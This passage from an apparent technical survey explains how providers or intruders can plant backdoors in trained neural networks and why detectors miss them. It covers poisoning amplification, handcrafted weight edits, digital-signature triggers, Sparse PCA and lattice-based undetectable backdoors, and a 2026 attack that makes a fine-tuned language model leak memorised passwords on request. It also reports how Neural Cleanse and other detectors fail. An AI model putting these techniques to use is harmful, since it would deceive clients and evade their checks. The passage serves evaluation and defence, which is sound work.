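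Both methods require the attacker to see the parameters. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement by adding a loss term that teaches an image classifier to return a piece of a stored training image when it receives a special pattern. The pattern specifies the image, the position within it and the colour channel. The classifier returns the piece through its class scores, one pixel value per score, so a classifier with 100 classes can return a square of 10 by 10 pixels in one colour. A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes could return squares of 6 by 6, so an attacker would need 192 queries to rebuild one colour image of 48 by 48 pixels. The attacker needs the scores, or probabilities from which to estimate them, and not just the winning class.

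Storing many images this way lowers the model's accuracy. One network's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 62.2% when it stored 5,000 of its 50,000 training images, a drop that almost any acceptance test would catch. Smaller thefts reduce accuracy less. Another network lost about two points when it stored 200 images, and a third lost nothing when it stored 100. Models that output whole images are more vulnerable. A network that marks regions in brain scans stored its entire training set of about 3,000 images with a 4.2% drop in performance.

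Luzon and colleagues propose a filter that recognises the index patterns by their entropy, a measure of how disordered the pixel values are. The patterns are simple squares and bars that look nothing like photographs. A less conspicuous version of the trigger worked poorly on convolutional networks, the usual type for images, but Luzon and colleagues expect others to design better versions. Like other input filters, the entropy filter does not help the client decide whether to accept a delivery.

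Li and colleagues published a similar attack on language models in 2026. It targets short secrets such as passwords for online services, identity numbers and phone numbers. Such data often survives attempts to remove it. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection that found national identity and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own machines, with no outside connection. Code supplied with the model detects the secrets, gives each one a number and adds a hidden training objective that makes the model memorise them. Once the company puts the model online, the attacker asks for the secrets by number. Each answer includes a check code, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model has made up.

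With the usual fine-tuning method on a 3-billion-parameter model, the attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly, and performance on the normal task fell only slightly. The reported loss may not include the hidden objective, so a normal-looking training log does not rule out a hidden objective, even when the client ran the training itself.

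## Editing the parameters directly

A provider can also train the traffic-sign network exactly as agreed, on the client's 39,000 images and with the agreed loss, and then change some of the 1.5 million parameters before sending the file. The dataset, the training program and the log would all be genuine, so an auditor who inspected them would find nothing wrong. Anyone else who can open and replace the stored file could also change the parameters.

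The client has to judge the delivered parameters without a correct set to compare them with. Known edits range from multiplying a few weights by a constant to changes that, under certain conditions, are provably as hard to detect as a well-studied mathematical problem is to solve.

### Amplifying the neurons that detect the trigger

Gu and colleagues used an edit to strengthen a backdoor they had already planted by poisoning. In their scenario, a user downloads the backdoored network for American traffic signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. Each neuron in a layer produces one of the layer's output numbers, and some neurons in the last convolutional layer respond only when the trigger is present, so the backdoor partly survives the retraining.

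Before publishing the American network, the attacker multiplies the weights leading into those neurons by a factor k. If a neuron outputs 5 for a triggered image and 0.1 for a clean one, setting k to 20 raises these outputs to about 100 and 2, ignoring the offset. The later layers receive a much stronger signal from the trigger, but also a little more noise from clean images.

The table shows the accuracy of the adapted Swedish network in per cent. Lower accuracy on triggered images means a stronger attack.

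| | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoor, not amplified | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Factor 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| Factor 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Factor 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| Factor 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

Gu and colleagues write that an amplification factor of 20 lowers accuracy by 3% on clean images and by 25% on triggered images. The 25% figure matches the gap between the honest and amplified networks on triggered images. But 3% is smaller than either drop in the table, where the amplified network's clean accuracy is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below the unamplified backdoored network's.

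This edit is crude because it requires an existing backdoor, so the training data was not clean, and it can leave some weights many times larger than their neighbours. A client might notice these by plotting each layer's weights. The experiment still shows that an attacker can trade clean accuracy for a stronger backdoor without any further training.

### Building a backdoor by hand

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) shows how to build a backdoor without poisoning, by changing only the parameters of an honestly trained network.

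A single neuron can act as a logic gate. For example, a neuron can take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiply both by 1, sum them with an offset of −1 and replace any negative result with 0. Its output is then 1 only if both inputs are 1, which makes it an "and" gate. Other weights and offsets give "or" and "not", and combinations of these gates can express any rule of the form "if the trigger is present, choose this class".

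The neurons in a trained network are already in use, so the attacker looks for ones that barely affect its accuracy. Hong and colleagues switched off each neuron in turn and measured the effect on accuracy. Among the neurons that made no difference, they chose those whose outputs already differed most between clean and triggered images. They then increased the weights around these neurons until the two kinds of image produced clearly separate outputs, and connected the neurons to the score of the target class. For deeper networks, they also adjusted the trigger so that the existing early layers would pass it on strongly.

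Small changes to the weights may disappear if the client retrains the model or adds noise to it, while large changes make the altered weights stand out from the rest. Hong and colleagues therefore kept the new weights within each layer's existing range of values.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and faces. They used four network designs and several trigger patterns, and compared the results with those from networks backdoored by poisoning 5% to 20% of the training data. The table shows some of the results for the handcrafted backdoors, as percentages.

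| Task | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fully connected | 97 | 94 | 100 |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 89 | 86 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 92 | 91 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Faces | Inception-ResNet | 98 | 99 | 99 |

The trigger worked on at least 96% of images in every edited network. Clean accuracy fell by up to three points, but often by one point or less. The edit did less damage than poisoning in one case, a fully connected network for house numbers, which kept its accuracy of 81% after the edit but fell to 74% when poisoned with the same trigger.

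A three-point drop in accuracy would give the traffic-sign client about 379 more errors, and the client would reject the model. A one-point drop would leave a model with 99% accuracy just about meeting the 98% target. The accuracy test therefore catches only clumsy edits. The attacker can try several times, because an edit took a few minutes on the simpler networks and about an hour on the face network.

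The attacker also needs little data. Hong and colleagues used 50 to 250 images, which did not have to come from the training set. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a success rate of 100%, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to achieve a similar rate. The low requirement matters more for an intruder who can access the finished model but not the client's images than for a training provider, who already has all the data.

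### What handcrafted edits leave behind

Tests that look for poisoned training images find nothing, because there are none. Several tests of the finished model are also designed for backdoors planted through training. For example, small image changes that fool a poisoned network tend to make it predict the attacker's target class. Hong and colleagues found this tendency in poisoned networks but not in their handcrafted ones. Another test measures how sharply the loss curves around triggered images. It identified poisoned networks but missed handcrafted ones, and a tester would have to know the trigger to run it. A statistical comparison of the weights did not reveal the edits either.

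Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small trigger, did no better once the attacker adapted to it. On images of digits, a checkerboard trigger covering almost a fifth of the image worked more than 98% of the time, and Neural Cleanse flagged the network in 10% of runs. A trigger that large makes a weak attack in practice. With a smaller checkerboard and an edit that worked 93% of the time, Neural Cleanse never flagged the network.

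Hong and colleagues argue that no defence will ever catch every such edit. They compare a delivered network to a compiled program from an untrusted supplier, in which no automatic tool can find every piece of malicious code. Some provable defences against adversarial examples are possible because the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, but a provider can set millions of parameters to any values. They also note that checking a property of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

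This argument is weaker than a proof, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and a client needs a test that works on the networks providers actually deliver. Hong and colleagues think that for any single backdoored network, some defence would detect it. But the client does not know which one, and running every published detector might cost more than training the model.

In a later paper, *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Cao and colleagues narrow the path through the network to one neuron per layer, adjusting these neurons so that together they amplify the signal from a chosen trigger. As the title indicates, the attacker needs no data. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes these neurons as unlikely to respond to clean images. As with the handcrafted edits, the claim that the attack is undetectable is based on tests against selected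 defences, which provide little evidence about how an untested detector would perform.

A neuron that stays inactive on clean images is a possible sign of tampering. Inactivity alone is not proof, because honestly trained networks also contain neurons that contribute almost nothing, and the handcrafted attack relies on finding them.

### Triggers that depend on a digital signature

A provider that edits parameters can also make the trigger depend on a secret key. Kaneko's theorem does not apply here, because the provider writes the rule directly into the parameters instead of teaching it through labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues do this in their first construction.

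It relies on digital signatures. The provider generates a secret signing key and a matching verification key. It can use the signing key to compute a valid signature s for any message m. Anyone with the verification key can check it by computing Verify(m, s), which equals 1 if s is valid for m and 0 otherwise. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a new message, even given many valid signatures on other messages.

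The backdoored model treats every input x as a message m together with a possible signature s. If h is the honest classifier, the backdoored one, h̃, gives

- h(x), if Verify(m, s) = 0;
- the attacker's output, if Verify(m, s) = 1.

In the earlier bank example, m could be the content of a loan application and s the altered last digits. The digits the provider sells to one customer are useless to anyone with a different application.

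The two models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To find such an input by querying the model, a client would have to forge a signature, which the security of the scheme rules out. The client therefore cannot detect the backdoor with black-box access, even with more test images or better-chosen queries.

However, Eggen and colleagues point out that a client with white-box access can easily discover the checking procedure, because it is explicit in the weights. The procedure also needs its own neurons alongside the original classifier, so the traffic-sign client's fixed architecture rules it out, just as it rules out a separate trigger detector.

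The construction also suits submitted digital files better than live camera input. A signature depends on the exact digits of the message. An attacker who submits a file can set those digits, but the provider cannot control every pixel value that a camera on a moving car will record.

Other researchers have tried to hide the cryptography from someone who reads the weights. Eggen and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Kalavasis and colleagues, which converts the network into a logic circuit, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit using indistinguishability obfuscation and converts it back. In theory this gives white-box undetectability, but nobody has demonstrated it on a practical network. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into language models so that no efficient tester can trigger the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. A tester might still notice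 something unusual in the model, which could give a client grounds to reject it without learning what it does.

### The Sparse PCA problem

To hide a backdoor from a client that reads every parameter, the provider has to make the edited weights look like ordinary ones. The best-developed approach uses the sparse principal component analysis (Sparse PCA) problem.

The task is to tell apart two kinds of lists of points, where each point has d coordinates. In the first kind, the points are pure random noise and scatter equally in all directions. In the second, they scatter more widely along one secret direction, which involves only k of the d coordinates.

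Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, state it as follows. Given t independent samples y₁, …, y_t, decide between

- y_j ~ N(0, I_d) and
- y_j ~ N(0, I_d + θvvᵀ).

N(0, C) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance C. I_d is the identity matrix, and using it as the covariance makes the coordinates independent, each with variance 1. The secret direction v has length 1 and exactly k non-zero entries, and θ sets the extra variance along v.

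Anyone who knows v can easily tell the two cases apart by measuring how far each point lies along v. The variance of those distances is 1 in the first case and 1 + θ in the second. Someone who doesn't know v could try every possible set of k coordinates, but there are more than 10³⁸ sets when d = 512 and k = 22. The data may well contain enough information to distinguish the cases, but nobody knows an efficient way to extract it when θ is small.

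The formal assumption is that no efficient algorithm for Sparse PCA has a constant advantage when k is at most about √d and θ is small compared with k√(log d / t). Support for it comes from the planted clique problem, which starts with a network where a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is linked. The task is to detect whether someone then secretly linked every pair within a small group. An efficient method for Sparse PCA in this range would also solve this problem, which Choudhary and colleagues describe as widely believed to be intractable.

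### A provable edit to a trained classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues had used Sparse PCA for a network with one hidden layer of random weights. Choudhary and colleagues apply it to classifiers that someone has already trained. They leave the early layers unchanged. These turn an image into a list of d features, from which the last layer or layers compute the class scores. The attack has three parts:

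1. The attacker picks a secret direction s in the space of features.
2. It searches for a faint pattern that, when added to almost any image, moves the features along s. The pattern changes each pixel by at most about 9% of the brightness range.
3. It edits the weights of the last layers so that movement along s raises the score of the target class.

If w_j is the list of weights that produces the score of class j, the edited version is

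w̃_j = w_j + η_j + ξ_j s.

Here η_j is random noise with variance τ² in each coordinate, and ξ_j is a random number with variance σ². The attacker gives the largest ξ_j to the target class. If the trigger moves the features by a distance β along s, the score of class j changes by about βξ_j, so the target class gains the most. A clean image's features have little component along s, so the ξ_j s term should hardly affect its scores.

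The noise η_j does nothing for the attack. It is there for the proof, which compares the backdoored model with a version that has the noise but no backdoor, w_j + η_j. Suppose that an efficient test could tell these two models apart. The following steps would turn it into a method for solving Sparse PCA:

1. Take the samples y_j from a Sparse PCA problem.
2. Build a model with weights w_j + τy_j.
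3. Run the test on that model.

If the samples are pure noise, this produces exactly the noise-only model, and if they have extra variance θ = σ²/τ² along s, it produces exactly the backdoored one. The test therefore solves Sparse PCA with the same advantage. When the attacker edits several layers, Choudhary and colleagues change them one at a time and add up the advantages. The total stays small if the number of layers is fixed.

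The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. The advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem gives no rate, so a client can't use it to calculate how well a test might do on a layer with 512 inputs.

Choudhary and colleagues also have to show that the noise-only model is clean. If the highest-scoring class leads by a margin of γ and the noise moves every score by less than γ/2, the prediction stays the same. They prove that the prediction is unchanged for all but a vanishing share of images, provided the original model usually has a clear margin and the attacker keeps the noise small enough. In their experiments, the noise-only models agreed with the originals on 97.2% to almost 100% of test images.

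### Attack success, accuracy and detection

The experiments covered edits to three kinds of network on three datasets, with ten runs each. One dataset, GTSRB, is the German traffic-sign benchmark from the running example. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design than the two convolutional networks. The table shows averages in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
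|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| House numbers | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
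| Traffic signs | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 but was much less reliable on traffic signs, where success rates had standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points between runs. A provider can partly compensate for this variation by making several edits and delivering the best one.

The abstract reports that clean accuracy falls by 1.5 to 8 points, but the detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The type of network explains most of the variation. Both convolutional designs lost between 5.9 and 9.1 points, while the transformer lost at most 1.4. On traffic signs, a seven-point loss would mean about 884 more errors on the client's test set, and the model would fail any sensible accuracy target. The transformer's 0.4-point loss would add about 51 errors to a model that would otherwise make 126, and the model would still pass easily.

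Choudhary and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and the newer trigger-reconstruction method UNICORN on ten pairs of models for each of the nine combinations. The distinguishing advantage, which is the absolute difference between results on backdoored and noise-only models, averaged 0.12 across all detectors and combinations. The table shows totals of the individual results.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Noise-only models flagged, of 90 | Mean advantage |
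|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

Taking the absolute value makes the detectors look slightly better than they were. With only ten pairs, a detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would still show an average advantage of about 0.16. Neural Cleanse flagged slightly more noise-only models than backdoored ones overall, so its 0.14 is probably chance. UNICORN may have picked up something real, since it flagged nearly twice as many backdoored models as noise-only ones. It caught five of ten traffic-sign transformers with no false alarms, but only one in ten of the two convolutional types, which is too erratic for any client to rely on.

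### How far the proof covers these models

Measuring accuracy is also an efficient test, and it can distinguish most of the backdoored convolutional networks from the noise-only ones. On CIFAR-10, the noise-only ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 points), while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). A client that rejected every model below 85% would catch most of the backdoored models and reject hardly any of the noise-only ones. This rule could not work if the theorem applied to these networks with a small advantage.

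The theorem also requires θ, the strength of the hidden signal, to be small compared with k√(log d / t), where t is the number of edited weight lists. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, this expression is about 17, but Choudhary and colleagues report values of θ between 419 and 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,000 to 26,000. They argue that θ does not grow faster than k as networks get wider, which would be compatible with the theorem in the limit but leaves open whether it covers the networks they tested.

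At these sizes, anyone who had the original weights could find the edit without solving a hard problem. After subtracting the originals, each list of 512 weights would contain noise of length about 23τ and a backdoor term of typical length 96τ to 160τ. The differences would all lie close to a single line. The theorem is meant to hold even against a tester who knows the original weights. In practice, the provider is protected because a client normally doesn't have those weights, not because Sparse PCA is hard.

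The proof shows that, if the hardness assumption holds, a sufficiently weak edit of this form is hard to find in a sufficiently wide layer. The experiments tested much stronger edits, and three existing detectors mostly missed them.

Eggen and colleagues object to the theorem's comparison model, which has random noise without a backdoor added to its finished weights. Honest providers do not normally add such noise, and a client wants to distinguish backdoored models from the ones honest providers deliver. The theorem covers only the difference between models with backdoored noise and models with ordinary noise. A test that flagged both could still be useful, as long as it passed ordinary trained models.

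Choudhary and colleagues answer this by defining a clean model by its behaviour, so a model that gives the same answers as a clean one is also clean, whatever its weights look like. Under this definition, a detector that flags the noise-only model raises a false alarm. This is a fair standard for accusing a provider of planting a backdoor, but a client deciding whether to accept a delivery can be stricter and ask about unexplained noise. The researchers ran the three detectors on backdoored and noise-only models but not on the original models, so their results do not show whether the noise itself is easy to spot.

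### Using directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues give a construction that doesn't need the added noise. Any network that can distinguish ships from trucks must represent the two differently, so some direction in its internal features leads from "ship" to "truck". They strengthen a direction like this, which training has already produced, instead of hiding a random one among the weights.

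The provider inserts an extra linear layer just before the output layer and trains the network normally. It then fits a linear classifier that separates the extra layer's activations for the source class from those for the target class. It takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and keeps only the largest entries, which gives the secret key ν. The provider multiplies the extra layer's weights by a matrix chosen to add variance θ along ν, then merges the layer into the output layer. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the delivered file has the architecture the client ordered. The provider doesn't alter the data or the loss, but anyone watching the training run could notice the extra layer.

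To attack, the provider searches for a faint image pattern that pushes the activations along ν. Each backdoor makes the model misclassify images from one source class as one target class. Eggen and colleagues tested 16 such pairs on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. They used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

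| Network and images | Source → target | Trigger success, clean model | Trigger success, edited model | Accuracy, clean → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, blood cells | Basophil → eosinophil | 0 | 89 | 99 → 99 |
| ResNet-18, blood cells | Basophil → eosinophil | 19 | 96 | 98 → 98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ship → truck | 33 | 93 | 94 → 91 |
| ResNet-18, tissue | Background → debris | 53 | 85 | 93 → 84 |
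| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Car → truck | 91 | 95 | 95 → 94 |
| ViT, tissue | Fat → background | 96 | 100 | 94 → 94 |

Across all 16 pairs, the trigger worked 85% to 100% of the time on edited models. Changes in clean accuracy ranged from a one-point gain to a nine-point loss, and the transformer again lost less than the convolutional network. Eggen and colleagues call the loss minimal, which is fair for most pairs but not for the tissue images, where ResNet-18 lost six and nine points.

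On average, the triggers fooled edited networks 93% of the time, but they also fooled unedited networks 53% of the time. For the blood cells, the edit accounted for almost all of the trigger's success. For cars and trucks, the trigger worked nearly as well without the edit, which added four percentage points, so such a trigger is mostly an adversarial example. The comparison may understate how vulnerable unedited networks are, because Eggen and colleagues designed the triggers for the edited ones.

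Eggen and colleagues do not prove that their edit is undetectable. The Sparse PCA argument requires weights with a known random distribution and a secret direction chosen at random. Neither condition holds for trained weights, and a capable tester could estimate ν by fitting the same kind of linear classifier. They conjecture that in some settings no practical test would detect the edit even with that estimate, because honest training also produces strong directions between classes.

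One standard check measures how much the weights vary along their main directions. In a square matrix of independent random weights with variance σ², these variances should lie between 0 and about 4σ² (the Marchenko–Pastur law). A larger value means that the matrix contains some structure. Training also adds structure, and trained layers routinely exceed the limit, so the client cannot tell from a large value whether the structure came from training or from the provider.

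This is a plausible reason to expect false alarms, but Eggen and colleagues do not report how often a test based on an estimate of ν would raise them. Both detectors they ran failed. Neural Cleanse did not reliably identify the target class for any of the 16 pairs, which is unsurprising because each backdoor affects only one source class. SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from a single image, often found patterns that worked just as well for classes the attacker had not chosen.

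The provider must also choose θ. A smaller value should be harder to detect but weakens the attack. On the ResNet-18 blood-cell model, a tenth of the usual strength cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 24%, while ten times the usual strength lowered clean accuracy from 98% to 81%. Eggen and colleagues have no rule for finding a value that is both effective and safe from detection.

Their conjecture also assumes a client that cannot train clean models of its own, which is true of many clients that outsource large jobs. The traffic-sign client's job is small enough to do in-house, so it could train a few clean models and check whether the delivered one has an unusually strong direction between any two classes. Nobody has shown that this would expose the edit, but the conjecture does not rule it out.

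## Choosing the random numbers used in training

A provider can plant a backdoor by choosing the random numbers used in training, without tampering with the data, the loss, the training steps or the finished parameters. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for two simple kinds of network. The client can't find the backdoor even by reading every parameter, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks, with a backdoor that is harder to detect but less directly dangerous.

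### Where training uses random numbers

In the traffic-sign job, training changes the random starting parameters thousands of times, so a pattern hidden in them may not survive.

Some methods keep their random numbers in the finished model. A random-feature model has a first layer of random weights, and training fits only the layer after it. This takes much less computation than training a whole network. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the best-known version, random Fourier features, in 2007 as a fast approximation to methods that classify an input by its similarity to the training examples.

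In both results in this section, the provider tampers only with a random first layer of this kind. The layer looks random in an honestly trained model too, so the client has no reason to expect a pattern in it.

### How the random Fourier backdoor works

The model chooses between two answers, +1 and −1. For an input x made up of d numbers, it computes m features,

φ_j(x) = cos(2π(g_j · x + b_j)),

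where g_j is a list of d random weights, b_j is a random offset, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The answer is the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

An honest provider draws every entry of g_j from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every b_j uniformly between 0 and 1. It then fits the weights w_j to the client's data using any method for training linear classifiers.

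The malicious provider first draws a secret key s, a vector of length 2√k with d entries, only k of which are non-zero. The provider then draws each g_j so that g_j · s is extremely close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. It fits the weights w_j honestly.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. The function cos(2πt) repeats whenever t grows by 1, and changes sign whenever t grows by a half-integer. Suppose that a model has two features with weights 0.8 and 0.6:

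| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g · x + b | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Feature value | 0.81 | −0.59 |
| g · s | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| g · (x + s) + b | 3.60 | −1.15 |
| Feature value with the trigger | −0.81 | 0.59 |

The weighted sum goes from 0.29 to −0.29, so the answer flips. The same happens with thousands of features and any weights, because every feature changes sign. The products g_j · s are not exact half-integers, so the answer might not flip for an input whose weighted sum is almost zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the fitted weights keep the weighted sums of valid inputs away from zero.

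When there are only two classes, flipping the answer gives the attacker full control over it. A 43-class version with one weighted sum per class would be less useful to the traffic-sign attacker, because the trigger would reverse the sign of all 43 scores. The model would then choose whichever class had scored lowest, which might not be "80 km/h".

### Why the two draws are hard to tell apart

The malicious weights follow a distribution called Gaussian pancakes. Honest weight lists form a smooth round cloud of points in d dimensions. The malicious ones form a cloud of the same overall shape, but divided into thin parallel layers at right angles to s. For a sign image of 6,912 numbers and a key with 83 non-zero entries, the layers are about 0.055 standard deviations apart.

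Someone who knows s can see the layers by measuring each g_j along s. In any other direction, the layers blur together. Even along s, the mean is 0 and the variance is almost exactly 1, so a test for directions of unusual variance, such as spectral signatures, finds nothing.

The evidence that no other efficient test does better comes from lattices. A lattice is all the points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Finding a non-zero lattice point roughly as close to the origin as possible becomes very hard in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot do it efficiently. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on this belief.

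The argument links the client's test to that problem in three steps:

1. Take a collection of weight lists that are either all honest or all from the pancake distribution. Use them as the first layer, fit the remaining weights to the client's data and run the client's test on the model. If the test can tell backdoored models from honest ones, this procedure can tell the two kinds of weight list apart.
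2. Anyone who can do that can also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). It gives the solver pairs (y, z), where y is a list of normal random numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. The task is to decide whether z is pure chance or is the fractional part of y · s plus a little noise, for some secret s. Keeping only the pairs with z close to ½ produces the pancakes.
3. An efficient method for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones.

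Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved the third step in 2021. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, a later proof by Neekon Vafa and colleagues needs only the assumption that lattice problems are hard for ordinary computers.

The difficulty of the client's problem depends on k, the number of input values the key changes, not on the full size of the input. A key that changes fewer values is therefore harder to notice, but it also makes the client's problem easier to solve.

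Michael Collins and colleagues wrote the September 2026 implementation with two standard Python libraries for numerical work, which shows that the attack needs no specialised software. Their statistical tests on the weights and on the models' behaviour detected no difference from clean models at any key size they tried. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because a few standard tests would miss many kinds of pattern. Most of their results also come from a sampler that only approximates the pancake distribution. It draws ordinary weights and throws away those whose product with the key is too far from a half-integer.

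### How much power the key gives the provider

Anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it to flip the model's answer on any other input. The backdoor based on digital signatures does not have this weakness.

A client that gets such a pair after an incident can use the key as evidence. In an honest model, g_j · s would fall within 0.01 of a half-integer about 2% of the time. The chance of this happening for 100 features in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰, so a client that found this pattern could be practically certain that someone had planted the backdoor.

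Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the key is far smaller than the changes needed for naturally occurring adversarial examples, which they put at around √d. For the sign image, √d is 83 and the key's length is about 18. But the √d figure comes from a geometric argument that most inputs have an adversarial example within roughly that distance, which does not rule out closer ones.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that an outsider can efficiently find closer ones, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what anyone else can do, and this backdoor scores below 1. The size of the key makes the claim plausible. In an honest model, a random change of length 18 typically moves each feature through about 18 full cycles of the cosine, and half a cycle is enough to reverse the feature's sign.

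If they are right, the outsider's method must work about equally well on honest models, since otherwise the client could use it to test for the backdoor. A client that orders a random Fourier model would receive one that outsiders can fool, whether or not the provider cheated. The dishonest provider would gain convenience, because one fixed pattern works on every input without further calculation.

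This also weakens a broader conclusion that Goldwasser and colleagues draw about robustness. Suppose a training method produced models with no adversarial examples. If a provider could backdoor that method undetectably, it could deliver a model in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish that model from a perfectly robust one. The reasoning is sound, but random Fourier features illustrate it poorly if honestly trained models of this kind are already easy to fool.

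### A version with ReLU neurons

The other construction uses ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer's weights are again random and stay fixed. The classifier averages the layer's outputs and returns "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. Training determines only this threshold.

An honest provider draws the weights from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. A malicious provider adds variance θ along a secret direction ν. This is the Sparse PCA pattern described under "Editing the parameters directly". To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds λν to the input, where λ sets the size of the change.

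If the numbers entering the ReLUs have variance σ², the ReLUs' average output is σ/√(2π). An ordinary input of length 1 gives σ = 1 and an average of 0.40. With λ = 2 and θ = 1, a triggered input at right angles to ν gives a variance of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, which raises the average to 1.20. Because the trigger raises the average, the attacker can turn a "no" into a "yes" but not the reverse.

The same change would also raise the average in an honest network to 0.89, because it makes the input longer. The classifier is not very useful, since all ordinary inputs of length 1 give an average near 0.40. Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a possible starting point for further training and did not try to optimise it. It shows that the technique is not specific to cosines, but clients are unlikely to order such a model.

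### Why disclosing the random numbers does not help

A client might ask the provider for the random numbers it used. In these models, those numbers are the first-layer weights and offsets, so a client with white-box access already has them. The proof covers tests that use them.

The client could also ask for the raw uniform numbers from which the program computed the normally distributed weights. The provider can produce these by converting each weight back into the corresponding number between 0 and 1. If an efficient test could distinguish those numbers from random ones, the client could test the weights efficiently by converting them in the same way and applying that test, but the proof rules out any efficient test for the weights.

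A provider that chooses the random numbers dishonestly could also use cryptographic techniques to prove that it trained on the client's data with the agreed algorithm. The proof would be valid, because the provider did run that algorithm on that data. The client therefore has to control where the random numbers come from, for instance by supplying them itself.

Cryptographers have faced the same problem. Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST had approved before researchers discovered a backdoor in it.

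### A statistically undetectable backdoor in deep networks

The backdoors above would become detectable if someone found a fast method for lattice problems or planted cliques. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor would remain hard to detect, because their bound also applies to tests with unlimited computing power. The bound covers networks of any depth that meet the three conditions given earlier: a fixed random first layer that reduces n input numbers to m numbers, where m is much smaller than n, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs.

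Training never changes the first layer, which is a matrix A of independent normal random numbers. The condition on the later layers excludes ordinary ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero. The proof instead uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small number such as 0.01.

The provider first draws a random pattern z, with +1 or −1 for each input number. If a is a row of an honest matrix, the product a · z is normally distributed with standard deviation √n. For each of the m rows, the malicious provider instead picks a tiny value for the product and then draws the row at random from all rows that give that value.

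As a result, A(x + z) is almost equal to Ax for every input x, so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for both inputs and give nearly the same output. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, Az would typically be around 100 in size if A were chosen honestly, but is around 10⁻²⁸ or smaller when A is chosen maliciously.

The malicious matrix does not follow quite the same distribution as an honest one. Honest matrices also have patterns that they shrink to almost nothing, and some have more of these than others. The provider's method is more likely to produce a matrix with many such patterns. If every matrix had the same number, the two distributions would be identical. The proof shows that the number varies little when m is much smaller than n, which limits the total variation distance to about

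√((m/n) · log(n/m)),

leaving out a constant factor and a term that becomes negligible as m grows. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, and the logarithm raises the figure to about 0.21. The unstated constant means that neither number is an exact limit on a test's distinguishing advantage.

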